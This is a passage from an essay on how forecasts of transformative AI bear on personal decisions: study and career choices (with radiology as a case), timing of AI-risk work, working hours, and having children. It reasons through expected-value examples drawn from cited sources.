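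For most students who doubt their course, changing subject is a better first step than leaving. Switching in the first year may add no time, but switching later often does, and the extra time matters more under short timelines. Suppose a student has one year left on a course with a 20% premium, and switching would add another year. To be worth it, the new subject would need a premium of about 23% in an ordinary future and about 27% on the example forecast.

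A shorter course suits people who want a particular job and know what it requires. If a two-year course brings a premium of 15%, a four-year degree would have to bring 21% to match it in an ordinary future, and 29% on the example forecast. Where a university will accept the two-year qualification towards a full degree, the student can take the short course first and decide in 2029 whether to continue.

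Dropping out is easiest to defend for a student who has several years left, pays high fees, doesn't much enjoy the course and has a good job offer that can't be deferred. Even then, a leave of absence is usually better than withdrawing. The case for staying gets stronger with each year completed, so even if the decision was close in the first year, it is a mistake to keep reconsidering it in the final year.

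### What happened to radiology

Students who switch subject have to guess which occupations AI will disrupt first. Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known guess of this kind in 2016, when he advised people to stop training radiologists. Radiologists work from digital images and many of their tasks are repetitive, so the job seemed easy to automate.

AI soon did well on narrow tests. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) reports that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet in 2025 American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average salary rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026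 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Mousa gives three main reasons. AI tools often perform worse in hospitals than in tests, with accuracy dropping by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Regulators and insurers resist tools that work without a doctor. And reading scans took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. That figure may be out of date, since many radiologists now work remotely and, as one reader pointed out, have almost no contact with patients.

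Demand for scans also grew as reading them became faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists could read more scans per day, but doctors ordered so many more that nobody lost a job. Imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hinton has since said he was too hasty. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he stood by the general direction of his forecast but admitted that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis.

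Predictions like his worried medical students. In a February 2019 survey of 101 students, 52.5% said AI threatened radiologists' jobs (Brandes, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*). *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, a review, cites another survey in which AI discouraged 17% of medical students from choosing radiology. In a third survey, reported in *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, about 10% of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty, 34% said it might and 57% said it wouldn't.

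Fewer seem to have acted on the worry. *Diversity in radiology* reports that applications to US diagnostic radiology programmes fell to 2,274 in 2019, the lowest figure between 2017 and 2021, and then rose to 2,577 in 2021. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that in France radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in 2012 to the seventh in 2017, and links the decline to the promotion of AI. But Hinton spoke near the end of that period, so he can't have caused much of the decline.

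It is still too early to say whether a student was right to ignore Hinton's prediction. A doctor writing in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton made it and was still in the second year of hospital training in 2024. A student at the same stage who chose radiology, which can take five or six years of such training, would qualify around 2028. Today's shortage of radiologists is only weak evidence about demand from 2028 to 2060, when that student would be working.

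Radiology shows that a famous expert can be wrong, and that AI can beat professionals on a test without replacing them within ten years. But we can't tell from one case how often either happens, especially when people cite that case because the forecast failed. Mousa mentions a contrasting example, content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

Radiologists also have protections that most workers lack. The main American public health insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a forum post, checked ten random radiology AI products. Patients could not legally use any of them, and only one had a billing code, which still required human labour. A commenter objected that such rules may exist partly because the technology isn't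 good enough. If so, radiologists' continued employment is some evidence of AI's limits, but better AI could weaken the rules.

Some hospital managers would like AI to replace radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. For now, hospitals are mostly buying AI to handle more scans during the shortage, according to a MedScout market report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

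### Judging an occupation

Anyone choosing an occupation can start by asking how quickly AI could take over its work. The risk is higher when the work follows written rules and produces on-screen results that are easy to check. It is lower when the work relies on physical skill or on judgement learned through practice. It helps to look at the whole job rather than a single task. A student can also ask whether customers would buy much more of the work if it became cheaper, as doctors ordered many more scans when the price fell. Advertised junior posts and what last year's graduates are doing give a better early warning than total employment.

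Legal barriers can keep people employed after AI can do their work. The forum post on radiology suggests checking whether customers are legally barred from hiring anyone else, whether a competitor who used AI would still have to pay the human, and whether that competitor would risk being sued. If all three are true, the job is fairly secure while the rules last. But rules that protect qualified workers do not require anyone to train new ones, so a hospital can stop taking trainees long before it is allowed to dismiss its doctors.

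Long training can also cancel the benefit of legal protection. Under the example forecast, a graduate who qualifies in mid-2031 can expect about 11.5 years of work before arrival. If legal barriers keep the job going for five years after arrival, that rises to 14.6 years. But if the protected job takes eight years of training instead of four, the expected working time is 11.2 years, slightly less than in the unprotected job. The longer training is then worthwhile only if the job offers higher pay or more satisfying work.

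The ease of moving on matters most when the other two are hard to predict. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, often into IT support and office work, which require no formal qualification. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. People who switch may already be more ambitious, so the move may not account for the whole gain.

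Being able to move into another job that lasts five more years is worth about as much as five years of legal protection, minus the time and pay lost in the move. Two courses that lead to the same starting salary can differ greatly in how easily their graduates can change jobs. An accounting student who also learns how a hospital or a building firm runs can move into other work if software takes over the bookkeeping, while one trained only on a single firm's procedures may have to start again.

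## Careers meant to influence how AI turns out

Someone choosing a career for its income needs to know how many years it will pay. People who want to reduce the risks of AI, or to improve what comes afterwards, also need to know when their work will matter most. A year of policy work in 2027 could matter far more than one in 2035, or far less. People who agree on when transformative AI will arrive can still disagree about leverage, which is how much difference one person's effort makes if it arrives at a given time.

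### A master's degree with three answers

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin considers someone who wants to do good through AI policy and can either take an entry-level job now or first get a master's in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028. He assumes the degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which the rest of the person's record matters more.

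If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two choices would have equal impact. Starting work now gives 7 years of work before then. Starting after the degree gives 5 years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to 7 years of work starting now.

Levin finds that the degree is only barely worth it once a full probability distribution replaces the single date. The example forecast gives the same result. The student gives up two years of work with an average survival probability of 90%, or 1.8 expected years. The 40% gain applies to about 4.7 expected years between 2029 and 2036, so it is worth about 1.9 expected years.

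These calculations count every year before arrival equally and ignore the years after it. Levin thinks the most important decisions will come both before and after the main technical milestones, and that some have probably been made already. He therefore weights each period by its share of the important decisions, using rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's forecasts imply about even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, yet he places 40% of the important decisions after 2036.

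| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Weight after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 |

If we count only the shares, the student misses 15 and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree comes out ahead more clearly than before. Applying the multipliers reverses the result, because the student then misses 45 and still gains only 18. Giving less weight to the years after 2036 doesn't change the comparison, since the degree makes no difference by then.

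Levin takes his reasons for the early multiplier from Greenblatt. Few people work on the problem now, and each person's work will matter less once world leaders and many others join in. People can also aim their work better if AI arrives soon, because they probably know which companies will build it, which techniques those companies will use and which politicians will be in charge.

If m is the early multiplier, the student should skip the degree when 15m is greater than 18, or when m is above 1.2. Levin's figure of 3 is well above that, but he says it may be totally wrong. He adapted it from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey by his employer, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Hardly anyone can estimate leverage precisely enough to tell whether early work counts 10% more than later work, which would favor taking the degree, or 30% more, which would favor skipping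 it.

The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the student can do half as much good while studying as in a job, through placements or part-time work, the threshold doubles to 2.4. If the degree's advantage never fades and later years keep their full weight, the gain rises from 18 to 34 and the threshold rises to about 2.3. At a multiplier of 3, the degree still loses under either change alone, but it wins if both apply, because together they raise the threshold to about 4.5. A degree that makes each year only 20% more effective loses even with no early multiplier.

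Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from his own master's and probably won't go back, but he does not conclude that nobody should get one. He points out that a degree is a fairly flexible investment for longer timelines. Research designed for a distant arrival of transformative AI has a further disadvantage, because the researcher must guess what AI development will look like by then.

### Whether early work really counts for more

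Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, tests the claim behind Levin's multiplier. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, by 2035 and by 2045. People usually argue that the earliest date offers the most leverage because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then and the risk of AI taking control from humans would be higher, so there would be more risk to remove.

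MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but think people overlook the benefits of extra time. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six. Researchers would also understand the problem better. But governments and other funders would also have had time to act, so the movement might find fewer good ways to use its larger resources.

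They also ask how much it is worth to prevent a takeover. The value of doing so is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover,

and the second term may depend on the date as well. A future in which humans stay in control could still go badly if a few people seized power, a war or pandemic wrecked civilisation, or societies committed themselves too early to poor values. Taylor made rough estimates of the chance of avoiding each failure, given no takeover and success in the rows above.

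| Taylor's estimate of the chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The note gives 14% for 2045, but the four estimates multiply to 16%. The future looks best on the 2035 timeline because an earlier transition is faster and more chaotic, which makes a coup easier, and a later one makes an authoritarian government more likely to lead AI development.

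MacAskill's estimates are much lower, at 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. But comparing dates requires only the ratios between estimates, and his are close to Taylor's. Preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.5 times as much by MacAskill's. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points on that timeline. The agreement is weak evidence for the ratio, because the two worked together and say that a different date might have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on another day.

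Forethought's advice depends on the kind of work. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once could plausibly reduce takeover risk enough on short timelines to pass this test. Funders probably can't, because new projects would have too little time to spend tens of billions of dollars on hiring and training people. If progress is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research at a human level, while people can still control them. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035.

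METR illustrates this difference between money and labour. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Benjamin Todd, reports that METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. Todd mentions this as a reason to donate, but because METR is short of staff, a donation helps on a short timeline only if METR can quickly use it to hire capable people. Someone who could either join such an organisation or earn money for it therefore has a reason to favour joining if they expect transformative AI soon.

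For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by helping societies reason better, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on dates around 2045. Such work is worthless if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines. They don't know whether the work itself would achieve more or less by then. Preventing coups may be an exception. If the United States leads the world in AI, Taylor estimates the risk of a coup there at about 22% on the short timeline and 7% on the long one, so there is about three times as much risk to remove on the short one.

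These conclusions can change the answer to Levin's example, depending on what the student wants to achieve. A student who plans to work against takeover could divide the multiplier of 3 by 1.3 to 1.5, to allow for the lower value of success on short timelines. That leaves 2 to 2.3, still well above 1.2, so the student should start work now. The adjustment is approximate because Levin compares different periods. A student who hopes to improve public reasoning may have no early multiplier, and should then take the degree.

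Leverage also depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney observes that people who think disaster is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, while people who think it very likely may see hope only if arrival is late. If a person's work reduces the odds of disaster by the same small proportion whenever AI arrives, it lowers the probability of disaster, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%.

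An optimist might put the probability at 30% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. The values of p(1 − p) are then 0.21 and 0.05, so the optimist's work does over four times as much good in the early case. A pessimist might put the probability at 95% if AI arrives early and 60% if it arrives late. That gives 0.05 and 0.24, so the pessimist's work does about five times as much good in the late case. Even if they agree about when AI is likely to arrive, the optimist can have good reason to prepare for an early arrival and the pessimist for a late one.

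Delaney finds the arguments for shorter timelines somewhat stronger and suggests planning for the date by which transformative AI is 30% likely to have arrived. In the example forecast, that date is August 2030. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic, and it suits the optimist much better than the pessimist.

### When slow preparation wins

In 2026, a first-year university student published a calculation comparing a "sprint" into technical research with preparation, which means staying at university to build deeper skills and help the field grow. The student gives the sprint a value of 5 and preparation 0 if timelines are short, and the sprint 2 and preparation 50 if they are longer. At even odds, the calculation strongly favours preparation, with an expected value of 25 compared with 3.5 for the sprint.

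Let p be the chance of a short timeline. The sprint is better when

5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p),

which simplifies to 5p > 48(1 − p). The threshold is 48/53, or about 91%. The student thinks that being so confident about anything this uncertain should be concerning, which makes preparation look safe.

The threshold is so high because the student assumed that preparation is worth 48 more than the sprint when there is time, while the sprint is worth only 5 more when there isn't. The payoffs were invented, as the student says, and other equally plausible ones lead to very different results.

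| Assumption | Sprint: early, late | Preparation: early, late | Chance of early arrival above which the sprint wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's payoffs | 5, 2 | 0, 50 | 91% |
| The sprint achieves four times as much if arrival is early | 20, 2 | 0, 50 | 71% |
| The sprinter can return to preparation and achieve 40 | 5, 40 | 0, 50 | 67% |
| Preparation succeeds one time in five | 5, 2 | 0, 10 | 62% |
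| Preparation succeeds one time in five, and the sprinter can return to it | 5, 8 | 0, 10 | 29% |

If "early" means by the end of 2030, the chance of early arrival in the example forecast is 32%. At that probability, preparation is the better choice in every row except the last, where the sprint is slightly better.

The chance of returning to preparation matters because the student is choosing what to do for the next year or two but treats the choice as one for life. Someone who chooses the sprint and finds in 2029 that transformative AI has not arrived can still go back to university, though they would have less money and might have lost their place on the course. They would also know more about what to study. The original payoffs apply to someone who would use up their savings and goodwill in the sprint, so a person comparing the two paths should find out what returning would involve.

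Moving into work on AI risks may also take less time than the student supposes. According to Qureshi, Todd thinks many people can do this within a few months by learning the basics, asking organisations what they need and completing a small project to show employers. The organisations he has surveyed need managers, accountants and communicators as well as technical researchers. A student could try these steps over one summer before giving up a degree.

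### Spreading bets across a community

Some members of a community can sprint while others prepare for a later arrival. Suppose 100 people can each prepare either for arrival by the end of 2030 or for a later arrival, and every doubling of the number preparing for a case adds the same benefit if that case happens. The best split is then proportional to each case's probability times its leverage. The example forecast gives early arrival a 32% chance, so with equal leverage, 32 people should prepare for it. If leverage is three times as high in the early case, the weights are 0.32 × 3 = 0.96 for early arrival and 0.68 for later arrival, so 59 people should prepare for early arrival.

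A newcomer should therefore look at what others are already doing. If 75 of the 100 were preparing for early arrival, the next person would add 0.96/75 in the early case or 0.68/25 in the late case. The second figure is more than twice the first, so the newcomer should prepare for late arrival, even though the early case deserves more people overall.

It isn't clear how people working on AI safety are divided between short and long timelines. In his Forethought essay, Ord suspects that they may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and begun to bet on it, but says the full range of their work is hard to see. Levin thinks the field may be close to the split his multipliers imply. Delaney suggests measuring the actual split, which would help newcomers more than another argument about which timeline deserves the most attention.

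One person usually can't divide their effort this way. An official who spends half the week elsewhere may miss the meetings where colleagues make decisions, and so achieve less than half of what they would by working full-time on either job. Ord also points out that people who share a goal don't each need to hedge.

Personal fit should decide who prepares for early arrival of transformative AI and who prepares for late arrival. Suppose an experienced government adviser could achieve 10 units of impact by preparing for early arrival or 12 by preparing for late arrival, while a student could achieve 1 or 8. If both cases are equally likely and each needs somebody, the adviser should prepare for early arrival, despite being able to achieve more in the late case, because the student could contribute so little to the early one. Their combined expected impact is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, compared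 with 6.5 if they swapped.

Delaney similarly advises people who already work at leading AI companies or in important government posts to concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary-school pupils to concentrate on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. Some work also needs many years because each step depends on the one before. Supporting a candidate for junior political office helps only if the politician has time to rise, and countries may need years to build trust before they sign an international agreement.

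Judgments of personal fit can also be biased. A student who enjoys university can easily decide that they are suited to plans that assume long timelines, and an employee who likes excitement can decide that they are suited to plans that assume short ones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that people also avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work useless. But feeling foolish later would not show that the decision was wrong, just as it is not a mistake to insure a house that never burns down.

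Preparing for AI to arrive later takes different work as well as more patience. Ord thinks the leading companies, the main techniques and the US government may all have changed by 2035. He therefore advises people planning for that world to rely less on the details of the present one and to be less willing to compromise their values for whoever holds power now. A longer wait might also open up some options. He says an international or European alternative to an American AI programme would be pointless if AI arrives in two years but could be the most important project if it arrives in ten.

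### If short-term work also pays off later

Ord argues for long projects, such as his book. A common reply is that work aimed at short timelines keeps its value if transformative AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines has no effect if it arrives early. Forethought partly agrees, because research that prepares for an early arrival also builds a group of researchers who can later work on other problems.

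Suppose that a short project achieves L if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 and t if it arrives later, while a long project achieves nothing in the early case and R in the late one. On the example forecast, the long project is better when

0.68R > 0.32L + 0.68t, or R > 0.47L + t.

With equal leverage (L = 1) and no lasting value from the short project (t = 0), the long project needs an R of only 0.47. The required R rises to 1.47 if the short project is just as useful later (t = 1), and to about 2.4 if leverage is also three times as high in the early case.

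The reply is therefore a convincing argument against long projects that would do up to about twice as much good as a short one, but it has little force against a rare opportunity to do ten times as much, which is the kind Ord has in mind. Most people probably have no such opportunity, so they have good reason to start with work that is useful soon.

People who start with urgent work can also change direction more easily. If transformative AI arrives late, they have time to make a new plan, whereas someone in the third year of a ten-year project can't finish it early when the evidence changes. But always starting with urgent work would neglect work that has to begin before it looks urgent. Delaney notes that nobody can rush the growth of a community at the end, and Forethought gives the example of building expertise in AI safety in China, which would take many years and matter most on long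 timelines.

### How hard to work

Ord writes that people are in a race against AI but don't know "if that race is a sprint or a marathon". Some companies are treating it as a sprint. For example, The Pragmatic Engineer quotes job descriptions from the AI start-up Lovable that ask for "long hours, high pace" and mention approaching AGI timelines.

Some of the best measurements of output over long working weeks come from British munitions factories in the First World War, where many men worked 70 to 90 hours a week. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed 122 weekly records from four groups of workers. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week, then more slowly, and peaked at about 63. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70.

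Working on Sunday also reduced output by about 10% for the same weekly hours. The estimates imply that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, despite 22 fewer hours of work.

These workers did repetitive physical tasks, mostly for piece rates and during a national emergency, so the exact thresholds may not apply to a policy analyst. The records also leave out anyone who was too ill to come in, which probably makes long hours look less harmful than they were. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) uses the same data to examine how people who don't recover from one long week do worse work in the next.

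Construction offers evidence about how long a sprint can last. Business Roundtable's *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980) concluded that working 60 or more hours a week for longer than about two months delays a project. The comparison is with the same crew working 40 hours a week, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Too much overtime can be too much of a good thing*. The Roundtable represents large companies, which have an interest in avoiding overtime pay, but its finding fits Pencavel's.

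Overwork may harm research sooner than it harms building systems, because tired people can keep up routine tasks while their judgement gets worse. Interconnects' *Burning out*, written by an AI researcher, says that overwork leads to narrower and less creative approaches, and that mental sharpness can decline faster than an athlete's physical performance. This is one person's experience, but a researcher who spends a month on the wrong experiment loses more than an extra ten hours a week could gain.

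Burnout seems common among people who work on problems like AI safety. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* describes a 2026 survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Burnout affected 59%, and 68% had trouble switching off from work. About half said psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, so the true figures for AI safety could be quite different.

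Long hours are only part of the cause of burnout. *Occupational Risk Factors for Burnout Syndrome Among Healthcare Professionals*, which combines many earlier studies, finds that the odds of burnout were 1.23 times as high among people who worked long hours and 3.14 times as high among those with high job demands. In AI safety, the stakes may be one of those demands. Clarity is Courage's *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a newcomer who was ready to make a major life change for the field, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Workload did not seem to be the only reason. The newcomer already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people in the San Francisco Bay Area kept talking about AI at lunch, at home and in the evenings.

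But working hours still matter over a longer period. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* cites a study that followed 2,960 workers for five years. Compared with those who worked 35 to 40 hours a week, those who worked more than 55 had 1.66 times the risk of depressive symptoms and 1.74 times the risk of anxiety symptoms.

Invented numbers can show when the extra effort is worthwhile. Suppose a sprinter produces 1.2 units a year and a steady worker produces 1. At the end of each year, the sprinter has a 20% chance of burning out and leaving the field for good, and the steady worker has a 5% chance of leaving. Their expected output before arrival is:

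| When transformative AI arrives | Sprinter | Steady worker |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly after 1 year | **1.2** | 1.0 |
| Certainly after 3 years | **2.93** | 2.85 |
| Certainly after 5 years | 4.0 | **4.5** |
| Certainly after 10 years | 5.4 | **8.0** |
| Example forecast, counting the next 10 years | 4.0 | **5.4** |
| "Fast" view from the first section, counting the next 10 years | 2.7 | **3.1** |

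The steady worker does better even on the fast view. If we triple the value of work in 2027 and 2028, as Levin does, the steady worker is still ahead on the example forecast, at 8.9 to 7.9, and the two are roughly equal on the fast view. Without that multiplier, sprinting does better on the example forecast only if the yearly chance of leaving is about 10% or lower.

A few people can work 60 hours a week for years, and someone who has done so happily before has reason to use a low figure. People who burn out may also come back after a rest, which would make sprinting less harmful than the table suggests. And an organisation might hire only people who will work obsessively, in which case the alternative is a different job rather than steady work at the same place. Someone considering such a job could try the pace for two months, after agreeing with a friend or partner which signs of exhaustion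 would mean stopping.

Shlegeris planned as if he had four years, which was long enough to leave time for learning. Bursts of work still make sense within a steady plan when there is a real deadline, such as in the last two weeks before a government consultation closes. A forecast of transformative AI is not a deadline of this kind, because the work continues if the expected month passes and the AI hasn't arrived.

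## Children, health and other long commitments

People who work at a steady pace often do so for the sake of their private lives, which also involve long commitments. How much a short timeline should change those commitments depends on when the benefits come and whether people can postpone the commitments.

| Commitment | When the benefits come | What waiting risks |
|---|---|---|
| A long-wished-for trip | At once | Usually little |
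| Buying a home | After the first few years, once they cover the fees | Higher prices |
| Exercise and diet | Partly at once, mostly in old age | Some permanent damage |
| Marriage | Partly at once, then over decades | Losing the partner |
| Children | Over decades, after a hard start | Never having any |

Marriage and children can keep most of their value even if AI destroys wages, so the main threat to these commitments is death. The calculations here assume an invented 25% chance that transformative AI kills everyone as soon as it arrives. Combined with the example forecast of when it arrives, this gives a chance of extinction of 5% by the end of 2028, about 13% by the end of 2033 and 20% by the end of 2050.

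Buying a home is usually easy to postpone. In the earlier renting example, a buyer needs four years to recover the fees and taxes, and has a 68% chance of reaching that point before transformative AI arrives. Kaufman writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he might prefer renting if his family did not already own. But a house still provides shelter after transformative AI arrives, and someone who has lost their wages may be glad not to owe rent. An insecure job is therefore a better reason to rent than the expectation that transformative AI will arrive soon.

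Marriage is different because the search for an alternative also takes time. *Should you marry her?* (Cotra, 2026) describes marriage as a promise that makes it worthwhile to invest in a shared life, for example by having a child or dividing up the chores. The main drawback is that each partner might have found someone better. Suppose a person who breaks up would spend three years alone before the next relationship. Over 40 years, the new relationship would have to be 8% better to make up for those years. It would have to be 9% better if transformative AI had a 25% chance of being fatal when it arrived, and 22% better if it were certain to be fatal. Short timelines therefore slightly favour committing to a good partner over looking for a better one.

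### Whether and when to have children

Having a child is hardest on parents at the beginning. A contributor to *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* argues that anyone who thinks disaster may well be two years away therefore has a good reason not to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant.

Suppose that parents lose 2 units of happiness a year for three years, including the pregnancy, and then gain 1 a year for 30 years. If they knew when the world would end, they would come out ahead only if it was more than nine years away. Someone who treated the median of the example forecast, the end of 2033, as a certain end would therefore decide against a child. Using the whole forecast reverses that answer:

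| Assumption | Parents' expected loss | Parents' expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| A quarter of arrivals kill everyone | 5.8 | 25.1 |
| Every arrival kills everyone | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| "Fast" view, and every arrival kills everyone | 3.9 | 3.3 |

People who would otherwise want a child rarely have a self-interested reason to decide against having one. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* reaches a similar view based on Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI, which it describes as far from "we're all probably doomed".

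In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, one contributor goes further and calls having a child basically a "freeroll", a bet that can win something but lose nothing. The contributor reasons that children are great if AI goes well, and that if everyone dies, it doesn't matter whether people had them. This is Kaufman's "rich, or dead" argument again, but the years the family lives before a catastrophe also matter. They may be happy, or the parents may spend them in dread. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, a mother writes that she cannot bear the idea that her son might not grow up. A friend reassured her that AI would lengthen his life on average, because it could extend it so much if things go well.

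The case for waiting depends on age, because a woman's chance of conceiving falls during her thirties and drops faster towards 40. In the second row of the table, a child is worth about 19 to the parents. If waiting three years lowered a 37-year-old's chance of ever having a child by 15 percentage points, she would lose 2.9 on average. She would gain at most 0.4 from avoiding the hard years if a catastrophe came first. For a 27-year-old whose chance fell by only 2 points, the loss would be about the same as that maximum gain, so her decision should depend on her job or her relationship.

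Some people hope to have children after transformative AI arrives, when medicine may be better. Kaufman suggests asking how a parent would feel if children conceived a few years later benefited from embryo selection or genome editing. That is reasonable to consider, but on the example forecast, a 36-year-old who waits has a 38% chance of turning 50 before transformative AI arrives. An argument for starting sooner is that rapid change might demand a lot of the parents' attention, and older children need less of it.

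The strongest reason to postpone or forgo children may be to work on reducing the risk from AI. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, accepts both putting family first and putting this work first. She doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive, but thinks a field would suffer if giving up children became a sign of dedication. Her compromise is to spend a lot of money on childcare.

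### What is good for the child

A child could be good for the parents and still have a bad life, or the reverse. The person who started the discussion of short timelines and children asked whether the happiness of a child who would die young might be false and meaningless. The parent of a toddler replied that their own childhood joys had been about books and games, with no thought of the future. Wise thinks most children are having a pretty good time by about age one, so even five or ten more years would be worthwhile for them. Her older children say they are glad to be alive even if humans do not last much longer, though a child would find it hard to tell a parent anything else.

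One objection is that parents should not create a life they expect to be cut short. A reader of Nikola Jurkovic's *Mourning a life without AI* argued that such a child would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. Another replied that they would have wanted to exist even if their parents had known they would die at ten. People also point out that around half of all children once died before 15. Those children mostly died separately, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill every child at once. That difference matters a great deal to parents and to humanity, but it doesn't change any one child's chance of growing up. In the example, a child born at the end of 2027 has about an 84% chance of reaching 18 without an AI catastrophe, or 32% if the arrival of transformative AI is always fatal.

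Wise assumes that the worst outcome is death, but others fear that AI might keep people alive in misery. If an ordinary life is worth 1 and a terrible one is worth −1,000, a 0.1% chance of the terrible life outweighs a 99.9% chance of the ordinary one. An equally small chance of a life a thousand times better than normal would make the expected value positive again, and nobody can estimate either chance that precisely. People who think preventing misery matters more than creating happiness can still reasonably decide not to have children, since a child who never exists does not miss anything.

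### What people say they have done

One couple put off having a second child indefinitely when their AI timelines shortened in 2020. The husband wrote in a forum discussion that they both really wanted one and could have had it by then. He was also spending two-thirds of his time in San Francisco while his wife and child were in Boston. A contributor to *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* decided against having a second child after raising their probability for 2040 from 30% to more than 70%, and said another child would have interfered with work on AI risk. The two accounts may come from the same person.

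Others with equally gloomy forecasts chose to have children. A person who had spent about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was having a child that year. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a young doctor in India planned to marry and have children, despite thinking the children would probably not survive to adulthood. One woman had assumed, before her first baby, that having a child would not be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was now expecting her second.

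These people chose to write about their decisions, mostly on forums whose readers already worry about AI, so their accounts cannot show how many people with short timelines decide not to have children, or how many regret it. A single account can still disprove a claim about everyone. The mother's account shows that the rewards of parenthood do not always take years to arrive, but parents who felt no such rewards after a month have less reason to post.

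The reasons people give may also be incomplete. *Maybe Baby* (Oliver, 2026) describes a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren and who mention AI alongside war, pandemics, climate change and housing. Oliver finds that people who give such reasons sometimes have more personal ones too, such as an unhappy childhood. Still, worry about AI has spread beyond the forums. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who came across apocalyptic warnings about AI while walking home from her children's school.

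Jurkovic had hoped to raise a family in a world similar to today's but now thinks he probably won't. One reader replied that he had more than a 90% chance of raising a family in a fairly normal way if he tried. Jurkovic put the chance of doom at about two-thirds, while she thought his family was very unlikely to die within 20 years, so they disagreed mostly about the forecast.

### Looking after one's health

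A short timeline weakens the case for habits that pay off only in old age. One contributor to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* who grinds their teeth decided against an uncomfortable mouth guard, because the damage might come too late to matter. The same person tried caring less about unhealthy food but found that too much of it made them feel worse straight away. Habits with quick benefits, such as exercise that improves sleep, are worthwhile on any forecast.

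The opposite argument is that medicine may improve so much after transformative AI arrives that it is worth taking extra care to live until then. To compare the two arguments, suppose that a quarter of arrivals kill everyone, half bring medicine that reverses most ageing and adds 50 healthy years, and the rest leave lifespans unchanged. Suppose also that a healthy habit would add 3 healthy years to a 35-year-old's old age and 1.5 to a 65-year-old's. The habit would also raise the chance of living until the new medicine by 5 percentage points for the 65-year-old, but by only half a point for the 35-year-old, who will probably live that long anyway.

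| Age now | Healthy years gained in an ordinary future | Expected gain from a healthier old age | Expected gain from living to see better medicine | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
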